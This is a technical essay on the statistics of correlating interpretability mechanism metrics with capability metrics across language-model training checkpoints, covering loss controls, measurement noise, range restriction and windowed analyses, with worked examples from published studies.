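Models with the same loss can differ considerably. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* changed the weights of one checkpoint very slightly, then trained the original and the altered copy on identical batches. After 200 steps, the two models' most likely next tokens differed in 35.7 per cent of cases and their benchmark answers in 16.2 per cent, although their validation losses were nearly the same. When a model gives two tokens almost equal probability, a tiny change can reverse their order while barely affecting the average loss. Overall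 accuracy also stayed about the same, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Equal loss is therefore weak evidence that two models work in the same way, even if their total scores also match.

### Three possible roles for the loss

Whether it is appropriate to control for the training loss depends on what causes what. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. A good control blocks misleading connections between the supposed cause and the outcome without blocking causal connections or opening new misleading ones.

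The table applies this to a mechanism, a capability and the loss. All variables have a variance of 1, and the loss has its sign reversed so that a higher value means a better model. Each arrow has a strength of 0.8 in the first two rows and 0.6 in the third. A strength of 0.8 means raising the cause by one standard deviation raises the result by 0.8 standard deviations.

| Role of the loss | Diagram | True effect of mechanism on capability | Correlation before control | Partial correlation |
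|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for general progress | mechanism ← progress → capability | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Step between the two | mechanism → loss → capability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Common result of both | mechanism → loss ← capability | 0 | 0 | −0.56 |

Controlling for the training loss works as intended if general progress drives both metrics and the loss measures that progress exactly. The metrics then correlate only because of their common cause, and holding it constant removes the correlation. In practice, the loss is a consequence of progress rather than an exact measure of it. Cinelli and colleagues point out that controlling for a consequence of a variable partially controls for the variable itself, so some of the misleading correlation usually remains.

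A mechanism may improve a capability by making the model better at predicting text, which also lowers the loss. Induction heads, for instance, make repeated passages easier to predict. In this case, controlling for the loss removes the effect by design, which Cinelli and colleagues call overcontrol bias. An effect of 0.64 disappears if the loss measures the improvement in prediction exactly. If the two correlate at 0.9, their formula gives a remaining coefficient of about 0.25.

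The first two rows of the table have the same correlations as each other, both before and after controlling for the loss, though the mechanism has no effect in one and a strong effect in the other. So when a correlation disappears after the control, an intervention on the mechanism is needed to tell whether the control removed a shared trend or the mechanism's own contribution.

Controlling for the loss would be appropriate if the researcher wanted only the mechanism's direct effect, meaning any effect on the capability that doesn't come from lowering the loss. Even then, the estimate can be badly wrong if something else affects both the loss and the capability. Suppose the first mechanism lowers the loss with a strength of 0.6 and a lower loss improves the capability with a strength of 0.5, for a total effect of 0.30. A second, unrelated mechanism also lowers the loss with a strength of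 0.6, and improves the capability by another route with a strength of 0.5. Controlling for the loss then gives the first mechanism a coefficient of −0.28, although its direct effect is zero and its total effect is positive. This happens because, among checkpoints with the same loss, those with a stronger first mechanism tend to have a weaker second one. The risk is serious because real models contain many mechanisms that lower the loss.

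The capability may also lower the loss. For example, a model that can do arithmetic predicts text containing sums more accurately. If an unrelated mechanism lowers the loss too, controlling for the loss creates a negative correlation between the mechanism and the capability. If two checkpoints have the same loss, the one with the stronger mechanism must have the weaker capability.

Cinelli and colleagues illustrate a similar bias with a puzzle from epidemiology. Babies of smokers had a higher death rate than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers had the lower rate. Smoking can lower birth weight, and so can more dangerous conditions such as malnutrition and birth defects. A small baby whose mother didn't smoke is more likely to have one of these more dangerous conditions. Comparing babies of equal weight can therefore make smoking look protective.

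Controlling for the loss does less harm when the mechanism affects the loss only through the capability. It then shrinks a real effect but doesn't create a false one, so it remains a valid way to test whether there is any effect. For example, if the mechanism has an effect of 0.8 on the capability, and the capability affects the loss with a strength of 0.9, controlling for the loss reduces the mechanism's coefficient to 0.32.

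Several of these diagrams probably apply at once in a real training run. The loss reflects general progress, some of which comes from the mechanism and some of which is the capability itself. The loss and the capability metric sometimes also overlap by definition. For example, the in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues is the difference between two losses, and the average loss over a text includes both. Controlling for that average therefore removes part of the capability metric, regardless of the causal relationships.

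### The S-curve example with an exact loss

Suppose the loss in the S-curve example falls in proportion to the rise of g(t). Each metric then correlates with the loss at −0.99. The product of those two correlations is 0.98, which equals the correlation between the metrics, so the numerator of the partial correlation is zero. Controlling for the loss leaves only the two independent noises, which is the correct result if g(t) is general progress. If g(t) is instead a slow co-development that also lowered the loss, the control has removed all of it.

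The result of zero depends on the straight-line relation. Suppose instead that the loss above its final level is proportional to (1 − g(t))². It then completes three-quarters of its fall by the time the metrics are halfway up. A straight line in the loss leaves about 4 per cent of the curve's variance in each metric, or 0.0066. The noise variance is only 0.0025, so the partial correlation is

0.0066 / (0.0066 + 0.0025) = 0.73

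although the loss contains no noise and determines g(t) completely. Plotting each metric against the loss would reveal the bend. Adding the square of the loss to the regression, or fitting a smooth curve, would reduce the remaining correlation. Ranks would help too, but they wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because noise scrambles the order of the checkpoints on the flat parts of the curve.

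### The S-curve example with a noisy loss

Measurement noise in the loss has a similar effect. Let s be the standard deviation of that noise, on a scale where the loss falls by 1 while g(t) rises by 1, and let the noise be independent of everything else. After the regression on the loss, the two metrics still share a variance of

V s² / (V + s²)

where V is the curve's variance, 0.151. This is almost exactly s², because s² is so much smaller than V. The partial correlation is therefore about s² / (s² + 0.0025).

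| Standard deviation of the noise in the loss | Reliability of the loss | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.997 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.984 | 0.50 |
| 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that doesn't come from noise. Even a reliability as high as 0.984 leaves a partial correlation of 0.50 between metrics that are connected only through general progress.

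Most of that correlation comes from the control itself. To remove the curve, the regression subtracts a multiple of the measured loss from each metric. The measured loss is noisy, so both sets of residuals contain the same noise. When s is 0.05, this noise accounts for about 98 per cent of the variance the residuals share, and the other 2 per cent comes from what is left of the curve. The residuals are independent from one checkpoint to the next, so the Durbin–Watson statistic does not reveal the problem.

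*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) demonstrates the same problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise in hot weather. Over 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, gave a partial correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the partial correlation was significant 92 per cent of the time with this noisier control.

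More data makes such errors more frequent, because a larger sample estimates the remaining correlation more precisely but doesn't bring it any closer to zero. With a reliability of 0.80, Westfall and Yarkoni calculated a false positive rate of 7 per cent for 30 observations with strong correlations, and 25 per cent for 30,000 observations with much weaker ones. In the S-curve example, a loss noise of 0.02 at each checkpoint would produce a significant partial correlation in about a quarter of runs with 100 checkpoints and about 99 per cent of runs with 1,000.

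### How precise the loss has to be

In the S-curve example, the noise in the loss has to be at most a third of the noise in the metrics to keep the false correlation below about 0.1. Multiplying the noise in the loss by the slope of the metric on the loss puts the two on the same scale. If a metric rises by 0.5 while the loss falls by 1 nat, a loss noise of 0.02 nats corresponds to 0.01 on the metric's scale. Because the limit is relative to the noise in the metrics, measuring only the metrics more precisely makes the false correlation larger.

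The researcher can estimate the reliability by computing the loss on two separate sets of text at every checkpoint. If their errors are independent and of similar size, the correlation between the two loss series is the reliability of each. The corrected partial correlation for a reliability of α is

(α r_xy − r_xL r_yL) / √[(α − r_xL²)(α − r_yL²)]

When the researcher has only one measurement, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend assuming a range of reliabilities and reporting how the conclusion changes. They use structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly, but the formula above applies the same logic to a single control.

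The correction is very sensitive to the assumed reliability when the loss explains nearly all the variation. With a loss noise of 0.05 in the S-curve example, the true reliability is 0.984 and the formula correctly gives zero. An assumed reliability of 0.99 would give 0.28, and 0.98 would give −0.30. Below about 0.976, the formula gives impossible values, below −1 or above 1. Comparing the loss on two sets of text also reveals only the errors that differ between them. If the loss on web text departs from the progress relevant to the capability, both sets will show the same departure, and adding more text won't remove it.

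### Validation accuracy as the control

*TopoGeoScore* is one of the few studies to report correlations across checkpoints under several controls. Hazratian and colleagues correlated their geometric summaries with test accuracy while controlling for the epoch, for validation accuracy, and for both together. Validation accuracy serves the same purpose here as the loss, though it is even closer to the capability. The validation papers came from the original period and the test papers from later years. The table shows rank correlations for one summary from each of four families.

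| What the summary describes | No control | Epoch | Validation accuracy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected pieces | 0.96 | −0.21 | −0.28 | −0.29 |
| Loops, from persistent homology | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Loops and circulation, from a Hodge Laplacian | −0.55 | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| Spread of heat through the graph | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The two single controls gave similar results. This would be expected for rank correlations if validation accuracy rose at most checkpoints, since ranking the checkpoints by accuracy would then give nearly the same order as ranking them by epoch.

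Adding a control did not always weaken the correlation. For the loops from persistent homology, the correlation rose from about 0.2 with either control alone to 0.37 with both. A control can remove variation in accuracy unrelated to the summary, which makes the remaining relation look stronger. It can also create a relation if the control is a common effect of other variables. The change of sign for the connected pieces may have a similar cause or be noise.

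Two training runs with 21 checkpoints each are not enough data to settle this. Even if the 21 checkpoints of one run were independent, a partial correlation with two controls would have to exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. With 42 independent checkpoints the threshold would be about 0.31, but checkpoints from the same run are not independent. Hazratian and colleagues also chose the summary in each family that had the strongest correlation under both controls, which exaggerates the values in the last column. They present the results as evidence about families of summaries and advise against treating individual metrics as separate discoveries.

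Controlling for validation accuracy also changes what the correlation measures. The partial correlation shows whether the geometry predicts the difference between accuracy on later papers and the accuracy expected from results on earlier papers. This is useful for choosing a checkpoint that performs well on new data, which was the purpose of the study, but it would be much less useful for finding out whether the geometry contributed to accuracy in general.

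### Comparing models instead of checkpoints

Kulkarni and colleagues' 108 models had between 4 and 75 million parameters and differed in the amount of training text, batch size, learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small). The mechanism metric was the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the part of the model that converts its final internal state into a score for each token. Effective rank measures how evenly the matrix uses the directions available to it. The loss was the outcome rather than a control, and the table gives its rank correlation with effective rank after different adjustments.

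| What the analysis removed | Loss on text like the training data | Loss on program code |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| Linear effects of model size and amount of text | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| A fitted scaling law | −0.72 | −0.69 |
| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.13 |

A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. The second and third rows therefore adjust for the same two quantities and differ only in the shape of the curve, but the adjustment in the second row removed most of the correlation and the one in the third removed none. Kulkarni and colleagues take the third row to mean that effective rank reflects variation in the loss that size and data don't explain. The second row makes that doubtful. The correlation may have survived in the third row because the formula fitted these very small models poorly and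 left much of the effect of size in the residuals. Reporting only one of the two rows would be misleading.

For these two rows, Kulkarni and colleagues removed the predicted part from the loss but not from effective rank. Adjusting only one of the two variables generally weakens the correlation, as it does in time detrending. In the S-curve example with a loss noise of 0.05, regressing only the capability metric on the loss gives a correlation of 0.09 instead of 0.50.

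The last row is the most informative, because training settings are a safer control than the loss. Developers choose them before training starts, so they can't be a result of the mechanism. Batch size affected both metrics, since larger batches consistently raised effective rank and the loss was lowest at intermediate sizes. However, controlling for the settings lowers precision. Cinelli and colleagues note that controlling for the causes of a variable reduces the variation left in it, and much of the variation in effective rank came from the settings. With 108 models, a partial correlation of −0.13 is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.1.

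Other comparisons across models have found correlations that remain after controlling for another variable. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) correlates image classification accuracy with intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a model's internal representations vary. Across 255 models, the correlation was still significant and negative on five of six datasets after controlling for the number of parameters. The correlation was −0.67 on ImageNet and −0.43 on CIFAR-100, but only −0.02 on Places-365. Model size is only one of many possible confounders, so this is a weaker test than the one in the last row for effective rank.

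None of these results transfers directly to checkpoints of one run. Model size and most training settings stay constant during a run, so they can't explain why two metrics rise together within it. A relation may also hold across finished models but not within a run, or the reverse. Kulkarni and colleagues examined one such case in the smallest Pythia model, whose loss got worse late in training just as its effective rank fell sharply. Earlier researchers had blamed the low rank, but an OLMo-style model of the same size reached a low effective rank without its loss getting worse. This second run was better evidence against that explanation than any adjustment to the first run would have been.

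### Choosing a loss that the mechanism doesn't affect

Judging by the diagrams, a researcher could reduce overcontrol by computing the loss on text where the mechanism should make no difference. A study of induction heads could exclude every token that continues a sequence already seen in the text, and a study of subject–verb agreement could exclude verbs. The loss on the remaining text still falls as the model improves in general, but the mechanism has little effect on it.

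Choosing the restricted loss requires some knowledge of what the mechanism does. The researcher can check the choice by disabling the mechanism in a trained model and measuring how much the restricted loss changes. This loss may follow general progress less closely than the full loss, and any progress it misses stays in both metrics as a shared trend. The researcher can report the partial correlation controlling for each loss. If it is near zero with the full loss but clearly positive with the restricted one, the mechanism may have improved the capability by lowering the full loss, or the restricted loss may have missed part of the general progress.

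## Restricting the analysis to a short stretch of training

To restrict the analysis to a window, the researcher keeps only the checkpoints from one stretch of training and correlates the levels of the two metrics across them. This requires no fitted curve or proxy for general progress, and it doesn't change the noise in each metric. But metrics usually vary less over a short stretch than over a whole run, so noise makes up a larger share of the variation within the window.

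### What a window removes

A short window reduces slow movement because it contains only a small part of it. The variance of a straight-line trend grows with the square of the window's length, so a window covering a fifth of the run has about 4 per cent of the full run's trend variance, while the noise variance stays the same.

Even 4 per cent can produce a sizeable correlation. The two metrics described earlier climb in a straight line and correlate at about 0.97 over 100 checkpoints. If only general progress connects them, their expected correlation is still 0.58 within any window of 20 checkpoints and 0.25 within a window of ten. A shorter window reduces the correlation caused by the shared trend, but it would reduce one caused by a real slow link by the same amount.

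Using a short window also does little to prevent spurious correlations between series that behave like random walks. A short piece of a random walk looks much like a long one, so two unrelated walks are about as likely to be strongly correlated over 20 checkpoints as over 100.

### When a mechanism forms abruptly

A short window is most useful when a mechanism appears within a few checkpoints. Suppose one metric jumps at checkpoint 40 and another at checkpoint 60, for unrelated reasons. They correlate at 0.67 over a run of 100 checkpoints because both are low at the start and high at the end. In a window from checkpoint 31 to 50, the second metric is flat and the correlation disappears. If two unrelated jumps were equally likely to fall anywhere in the run, they would land within two checkpoints of each other only about 5 per cent of the time. Close agreement in timing is therefore less likely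 to happen by chance than a high correlation over the whole run, although real jumps may cluster where models learn fastest, which would make coincidences more common.

The induction-head transition is one example. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found others in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "9" after "1 ... 9 1 ... 8". The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing of this jump varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never solved the task. In the run they examined closely, attention heads changed from nearly uniform attention to recognisable patterns, such as attending to the previous token,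 over the same interval.

Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance. Some improvement was to be expected, because they had selected those heads because each one raised the probability of the answer on the same prompt. The result still shows that the attention patterns were nearly all the earlier checkpoint lacked, which a correlation inside the window could not have shown.

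A window that suits one mechanism may miss another. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) dated two changes in the attention heads of OLMo and OLMoE, both models of the 1-billion-parameter class. Induction circuits formed after about 23 billion tokens in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. Attention sinks, heads that direct much of their attention to the start of the text, became common only after 264 billion and 419 billion tokens, respectively. When it formed, the induction circuit shared only about a third of its heads with the final circuit. If a researcher identifies the heads at the end of training and measures them in an early window, the metric may leave out heads that belonged to the circuit at that point.

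### How a smaller spread lowers the correlation

Statisticians call the loss of correlation in a narrower sample range restriction. They measure the narrowing by the u-ratio, which *Direct Selection* defines as the standard deviation in the restricted sample divided by the standard deviation in the full one. The companion chapter *Indirect Selection* relates this ratio to reliability. In the S-curve example, the two metrics share one curve and have equal noise, so their correlation equals the reliability of each. If R is the correlation over the whole run, the formula can be rearranged to give

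correlation in the window = 1 − (1 − R) / u²

Noise makes up a share 1 − R of the variance over the whole run. If the total variance is multiplied by u² and the noise variance stays the same, that share becomes (1 − R)/u². If the metrics have different amounts of noise, the researcher can apply the formula to each metric's reliability and take the square root of the product of the results.

The table applies it to the S-curve example, where R is 0.984 before rounding.

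| Checkpoints | Standard deviation of the curve | Standard deviation of each metric | u | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.389 | 0.392 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 41–60 | 0.137 | 0.146 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| 21–40 or 61–80 | 0.064 | 0.081 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| 1–20 or 81–100 | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The correlation falls from 0.88 in the middle 20 checkpoints to 0.05 in the last 20, although both metrics follow the same curve with the same amount of noise throughout. It falls because both metrics level off late in training, but a researcher who compared the two windows might conclude that the mechanism had stopped mattering. Late windows are better suited to measuring noise, and Nishida and colleagues used the last 20 per cent of checkpoints for this in their study of unstable benchmark scores.

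A better-known formula, Thorndike Case 2, gives different answers. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* describes it as a correction for samples selected by measured score, as when an employer hires only applicants above a certain test result. It would predict correlations of 0.90 for the middle window and 0.58 for the last. The second figure is far too high because Case 2 assumes that selection leaves the regression slope unchanged. A window selects by time instead, and in the last 20 checkpoints nearly all the variation in the mechanism metric is noise, so the slope falls from 0.98 to 0.05.

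Running the formula backwards to "correct" a weak correlation in a window to its value over the whole run assumes that all the additional variation outside the window is shared, which is what the researcher was trying to find out. In the last window, this correction would turn an observed correlation of exactly zero into 0.98.

### The uncertainty from 20 checkpoints

The usual confidence interval for a correlation r uses Fisher's transformation, arctanh(r), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) when the n points are independent. With 20 points, the 95 per cent interval is 0.72 to 0.95 for the middle window's correlation of 0.88, and −0.40 to 0.48 for the last window's 0.05. *Assessing time series correlation significance* warns that intervals calculated this way are too narrow when successive points depend on each other.

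In the middle window, both metrics climb steadily, and each has a correlation of about 0.75 between neighbouring checkpoints. If p and q are these correlations in the two series, the effective sample size is n(1 − pq) / (1 + pq). The 20 points are then equivalent to about six independent ones, which widens the confidence interval for the correlation between the metrics to between 0.25 and 0.99. Six is a rough figure because the formula is meant for series without a trend. The last window is almost pure noise, so its interval hardly changes, and the intervals for the two windows now overlap.

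The dependence is also difficult to estimate from the window. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a test that estimates the variance of the correlation between two series by summing products of their autocovariances. In a finite sample this estimate can be negative, in which case the test uses 1/n, the value for series with no autocorrelation. In a short window, the test can therefore fail to correct for autocorrelation without the user noticing.

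### How long the window should be

Brain-imaging researchers face a similar choice when they track how the connection between two brain regions changes during a scan. *Assessment of dynamic functional connectivity in resting‐state fMRI* reports that a short window captures rapid changes but introduces spurious fluctuations, and advises setting the length in advance. *Abnormal Insular Dynamic Functional Connectivity and Its Relation to Social Dysfunctioning* follows the common rule that a window should last at least one full period of the slowest fluctuation in the data.

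The rise in the S-curve example resembles half of a wave with a period of 88 checkpoints, so this rule would require a window covering nearly the whole run. Restricting the window is the wrong method for a change that slow. A window used to study a jump should include several checkpoints before and after it, because otherwise there is no stable level to compare the jump with.

### Choosing a window by the outcome

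In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for internal signs that a model was beginning to generalise, meaning that its test performance improved after its loss on the relevant training examples had levelled off. They studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that chooses which experts process each token. The sequence of experts chosen across the layers is called the input's pathway.

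They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and computed two mechanism metrics on training examples the model had already memorised. Pathway distance counts the changes needed to turn one example's pathway into another's. Pathway consistency measures how smoothly the choice of experts carries over from each layer to the next. To measure capability, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it in four domains. For each domain, they then correlated the metrics with test accuracy, but only from the point when accuracy began its sustained rise.

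| Correlation with test accuracy | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

This restriction must have left few checkpoints, because the rank correlations published alongside these figures take values that are consistent with only about four to six checkpoints per domain. In the common sense domain, the rank correlation was 0.9747 in absolute value, which is the result for five checkpoints when the two rankings agree perfectly except for one tie.

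The restriction excludes checkpoints where the model answers at random, because accuracy does not measure progress there and including them would mix two different conditions. But a window that begins where accuracy starts to rise will contain a trend in accuracy, and almost any other quantity that moves steadily in one direction will correlate strongly with accuracy inside it. The numbers 1 to 5, for example, correlate at 0.98 with their squares and at 0.99 with their square roots, about as strongly as the pathway metrics correlate with accuracy. In the S-curve example, a search for the stretch where the capability rises fastest would lead to the middle of the run. The correlation is also highest there, whether g(t) is general progress or a slow co-development.

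The same choice pushes the loss's correlations towards zero through range restriction, because the study is about improvement that continues after the loss has levelled off. With five independent points, the correlation between unrelated series has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the scattered values in the last two rows of the table are not surprising. They don't show that the loss would be a poor guide over the whole run.

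The window also leaves out checkpoints that matter for the metrics' proposed use, monitoring training without running benchmarks. Early in training, most inputs followed nearly identical pathways, so the distance was low before the model had learned much. It rose as the model memorised individual examples and fell again later. A low distance can therefore occur in a barely trained model or a capable one.

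Some of the other evidence in the study is stronger. Pathway distance fell within domains but fluctuated without a steady decline between mathematics and code examples, so the fall was not a uniform drift in routing. Li, Fan and Zhou also repeated the analysis on a model with 55 million parameters and again found strong correlations, mostly above 0.8 in absolute value. Those rank correlations are all multiples of 0.1, as they would be with five checkpoints and no ties. A simple check would be to correlate accuracy with the checkpoint number in the same window. If that correlation is just as high, the data from this window can't show whether the pathway metrics track accuracy or simply change with training time.

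### A correlation that changes sign

A short window can also reveal changes that a correlation over the whole run conceals. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the effective rank of the final internal representations in OLMo and Pythia models. Kulkarni and colleagues applied the same kind of measure to the unembedding matrix, but here it describes how evenly the representations spread over the available directions. It collapsed during the first steps, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again as the representations became concentrated in fewer directions.

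Accuracy on SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, improved during both the expansion and the later compression. Its correlation with effective rank should therefore be positive when measured only during the expansion and negative when measured only during the compression. The published correlations cover whole runs and are all negative, from −0.62 to −0.89.

The correlation over a whole run depends heavily on how long each phase lasts and how many checkpoints fall within it. Suppose that accuracy rises linearly, while effective rank rises at a constant rate and then falls at the same rate. If effective rank peaks a quarter of the way through the run, the overall correlation is −0.90. It is zero if the peak comes halfway through and 0.90 if it comes three-quarters of the way through. In all three cases, the correlation is 1 before the peak and −1 after it.

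The result also depends on which capability is measured. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, improved mostly during the compression, so it would hardly vary in a window within the expansion. Range restriction alone would then bring its correlation with effective rank close to zero.

A negative correlation between effective rank and accuracy also does not mean that the model would do better with fewer directions. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions of Pythia 1B's representations, accuracy on SciQ fell from 84 to 23 per cent, roughly the level of guessing. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 85 per cent. The model evidently relied on many weaker directions, although its accuracy had tended to be higher when effective rank was lower.

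Correlations computed within short windows can change sign from one stage of training to another. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) measured how clearly the main directions of movement in a model's weights stood out from the noise, and correlated this with validation loss in windows of seven checkpoints. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the correlation was about −0.95 late in pretraining, 0.83 after a switch to new training data and −0.75 once the model had begun to overfit. With seven independent points, a correlation would need to exceed 0.75 in magnitude to be significant. These points were far from independent, because each value of the spectral measure came from ten successive weight changes and shared nine of them with the next value.

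In the same paper, the correlation within a phase depends heavily on how the phase's boundaries are chosen. Xu divided the training of a smaller model, trained on children's stories, into phases in three ways and correlated the two series during the phase in which the spectral measure collapsed. The average correlation over four seeds was 0.64, 0.86 or 0.94, depending on the method. Xu considers the method that gave 0.94 the most robust because its results varied least between seeds. But that method places the boundaries where the spectral measure changes direction, so it selects a stretch in which one of the two series has a steady trend.

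### Thresholds from sliding windows

If a researcher moves a window along the run one checkpoint at a time, some positions will give high correlations by chance. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, set a separate threshold for each position. They trained pairs of small image classifiers whose initial weights differed by no more than one part in a hundred million, to find out when the two accuracy curves stopped moving together.

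Their method has four steps:

1. Take a window of 20 epochs, fit a straight line to each accuracy curve inside it and subtract the line.
2. Correlate the residuals.
3. Shift one of the two segments in a circle, so that values pushed off the end return at the beginning, and correlate again. Doing this 250 times with random shifts gives 250 null correlations, whose middle 95 per cent form a band.
4. Move the window by one epoch and repeat.

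The curves counted as decorrelated at the first window in which the real correlation lay within the band, was not significant in an ordinary test and was below 0.5 in absolute value. In the illustrated example, this happened at epoch 20. The 0.5 limit is redundant here, because with 20 points any correlation above about 0.44 in absolute value is already significant in the ordinary test.

Circular shifts preserve most of the order within each segment while breaking its alignment with the other segment, so they are a better reference than fully shuffled data. But a segment of 20 values has only 19 different non-zero shifts, so the 250 null correlations are repeats of the same 19 values. The 95 per cent band then usually runs from the lowest of the 19 to the highest. For independent noise, the real correlation is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 correlations (itself and the 19 null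 values), so it falls outside the band about 10 per cent of the time instead of 5.

Anyone adapting the method to a mechanism and a capability also has to decide whether to keep the detrending. In the middle window of the S-curve example, subtracting a straight line lowers the expected correlation from 0.88 to less than 0.01, so the test would find no relation. Without detrending, the test would find a relation between almost any two rising series. For example, two straight lines over 20 checkpoints correlate perfectly before shifting, but at no more than 0.71 after any circular shift. The method therefore suits fast fluctuations, such as those of the paired classifiers, better than a slow rise.

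Testing more windows also produces more chance findings. A run of 100 checkpoints contains 81 overlapping windows of 20, so at an error rate of 10 per cent about eight would fall outside their bands by chance, often in clusters. To set a stricter threshold, the researcher can simulate many pairs of unrelated series, record the most extreme window correlation in each pair and take the 95th percentile of those extremes. If several seeds are available, the researcher can replace the simulated pairs with real ones by pairing the mechanism metric of one run with the capability metric of another. Ten seeds give 90 such pairs, which keep any trend or event that follows the same schedule in every run.

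A correlation measured in short windows can vary from one window to the next even when the underlying relation is constant, because each window contains a small sample. *Dynamic functional connectivity as a neural correlate of fatigue in multiple sclerosis* tested whether the differences between windows were real by comparing each person's brain signals with 100 randomised copies. The copies kept the signals' autocorrelation and overall correlation but scrambled the timing, and the correlation varied more between windows in the real data than in the copies. This kind of randomisation works best on signals that fluctuate around a stable level, so it would be hard to apply to a metric that rises only once.

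### Fixing and reporting a window

A window is most convincing if the researcher could not have chosen it for its result.

1. Fix the length from the timescale in the hypothesis.
2. Fix the position from other runs, or from events that the developers planned, such as the end of the learning-rate warm-up. When the timing varies between seeds, as Baherwani and colleagues found, fix a rule instead of a step number. The rule could centre the window on the checkpoint at which the mechanism metric first crosses a set value, which leaves the capability free to change or not. The same steps in runs where the mechanism formed at another time then serve as a comparison.
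3. Report the standard deviation of both metrics inside the window beside their checkpoint noise. In the last 20 checkpoints of the S-curve example, these are 0.051 and 0.05, so a reader can see that a low correlation means very little.
4. Show the neighbouring windows, and move the boundaries. For the S-curve example, five adjacent windows would give expected correlations of 0.05, 0.62, 0.88, 0.62 and 0.05.
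5. Repeat the analysis in every available run, and report the standard deviation between runs beside the mean correlation, as *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* does.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* illustrates the fourth step with averages instead of correlations. It averages over the second half of training and then varies the starting checkpoint. For every starting point, downstream performance improved in 11 of the 12 pairs of models and verbatim retrieval improved in all 12, while the average for the grammar scores had the opposite sign from the last checkpoint in five or six pairs.

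## Comparing the treatments on the same training runs

Few studies apply several treatments to the same runs, so it is usually hard to tell how much a result depends on the choice of treatment. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?*, an October 2026 study by Li, Fan, Yong and Tran, is an exception. It gives correlations for levels, for three fitted trends and for changes over one epoch, all from the same 90 fine-tuning runs, in which a finished model is trained further on a particular task.

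### Ninety fine-tuning runs

During fine-tuning, a model's accuracy on its training examples often keeps rising after its accuracy on held-out examples has levelled off. Li, Fan, Yong and Tran attribute the growing gap to later updates, which fit peculiarities of a few training examples and help little with new ones. Earlier updates draw on patterns that many examples share, so they also help with new examples.

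If this is right, different examples should come to depend on different weights. The four researchers measured this on 128 fixed training examples at every checkpoint:

1. For each example, they computed how sensitive the loss was to each weight in certain parts of the last few layers.
2. They dropped the signs and divided by the total, which left the share of the example's sensitivity that fell on each weight.
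3. They averaged the squared distance between each example's shares and the mean shares.

The result, which can be called gradient dispersion, is zero if all examples depend on the same weights in the same proportions. This comparison uses it as the mechanism metric and uses the gap between training and validation accuracy in place of a capability metric.

The models were RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B. Each learned six tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, with five runs per task, each using a different random seed. Runs lasted ten epochs, and the gap grew on average from 12.4 percentage points near epoch 2 to 16.7 at the end. The table gives the mean correlation within runs and, in brackets, the number of runs in which the correlation was positive.

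| Treatment | RoBERTa (30 runs) | DeBERTa (30 runs) | Qwen3 (30 runs) | All 90 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.877 (30) | 0.878 (30) | 0.770 (30) | 0.841 (90) |
| Linear trend removed | 0.795 (30) | 0.807 (30) | 0.715 (29) | 0.772 (89) |
| Quadratic trend removed | 0.524 (28) | 0.559 (30) | 0.323 (24) | 0.468 (82) |
| Logarithmic trend removed | 0.475 (28) | 0.521 (28) | 0.308 (23) | 0.435 (79) |
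| One-epoch changes | 0.644 (30) | 0.596 (29) | 0.522 (26) | 0.587 (85) |

The last row contains long differences. According to the study's supplement, each run had 20 to 22 checkpoints, about one every half epoch, so a one-epoch change spans about two checkpoint intervals. The study doesn't report correlations for first differences, which would probably have been lower because noise would have made up more of each change.

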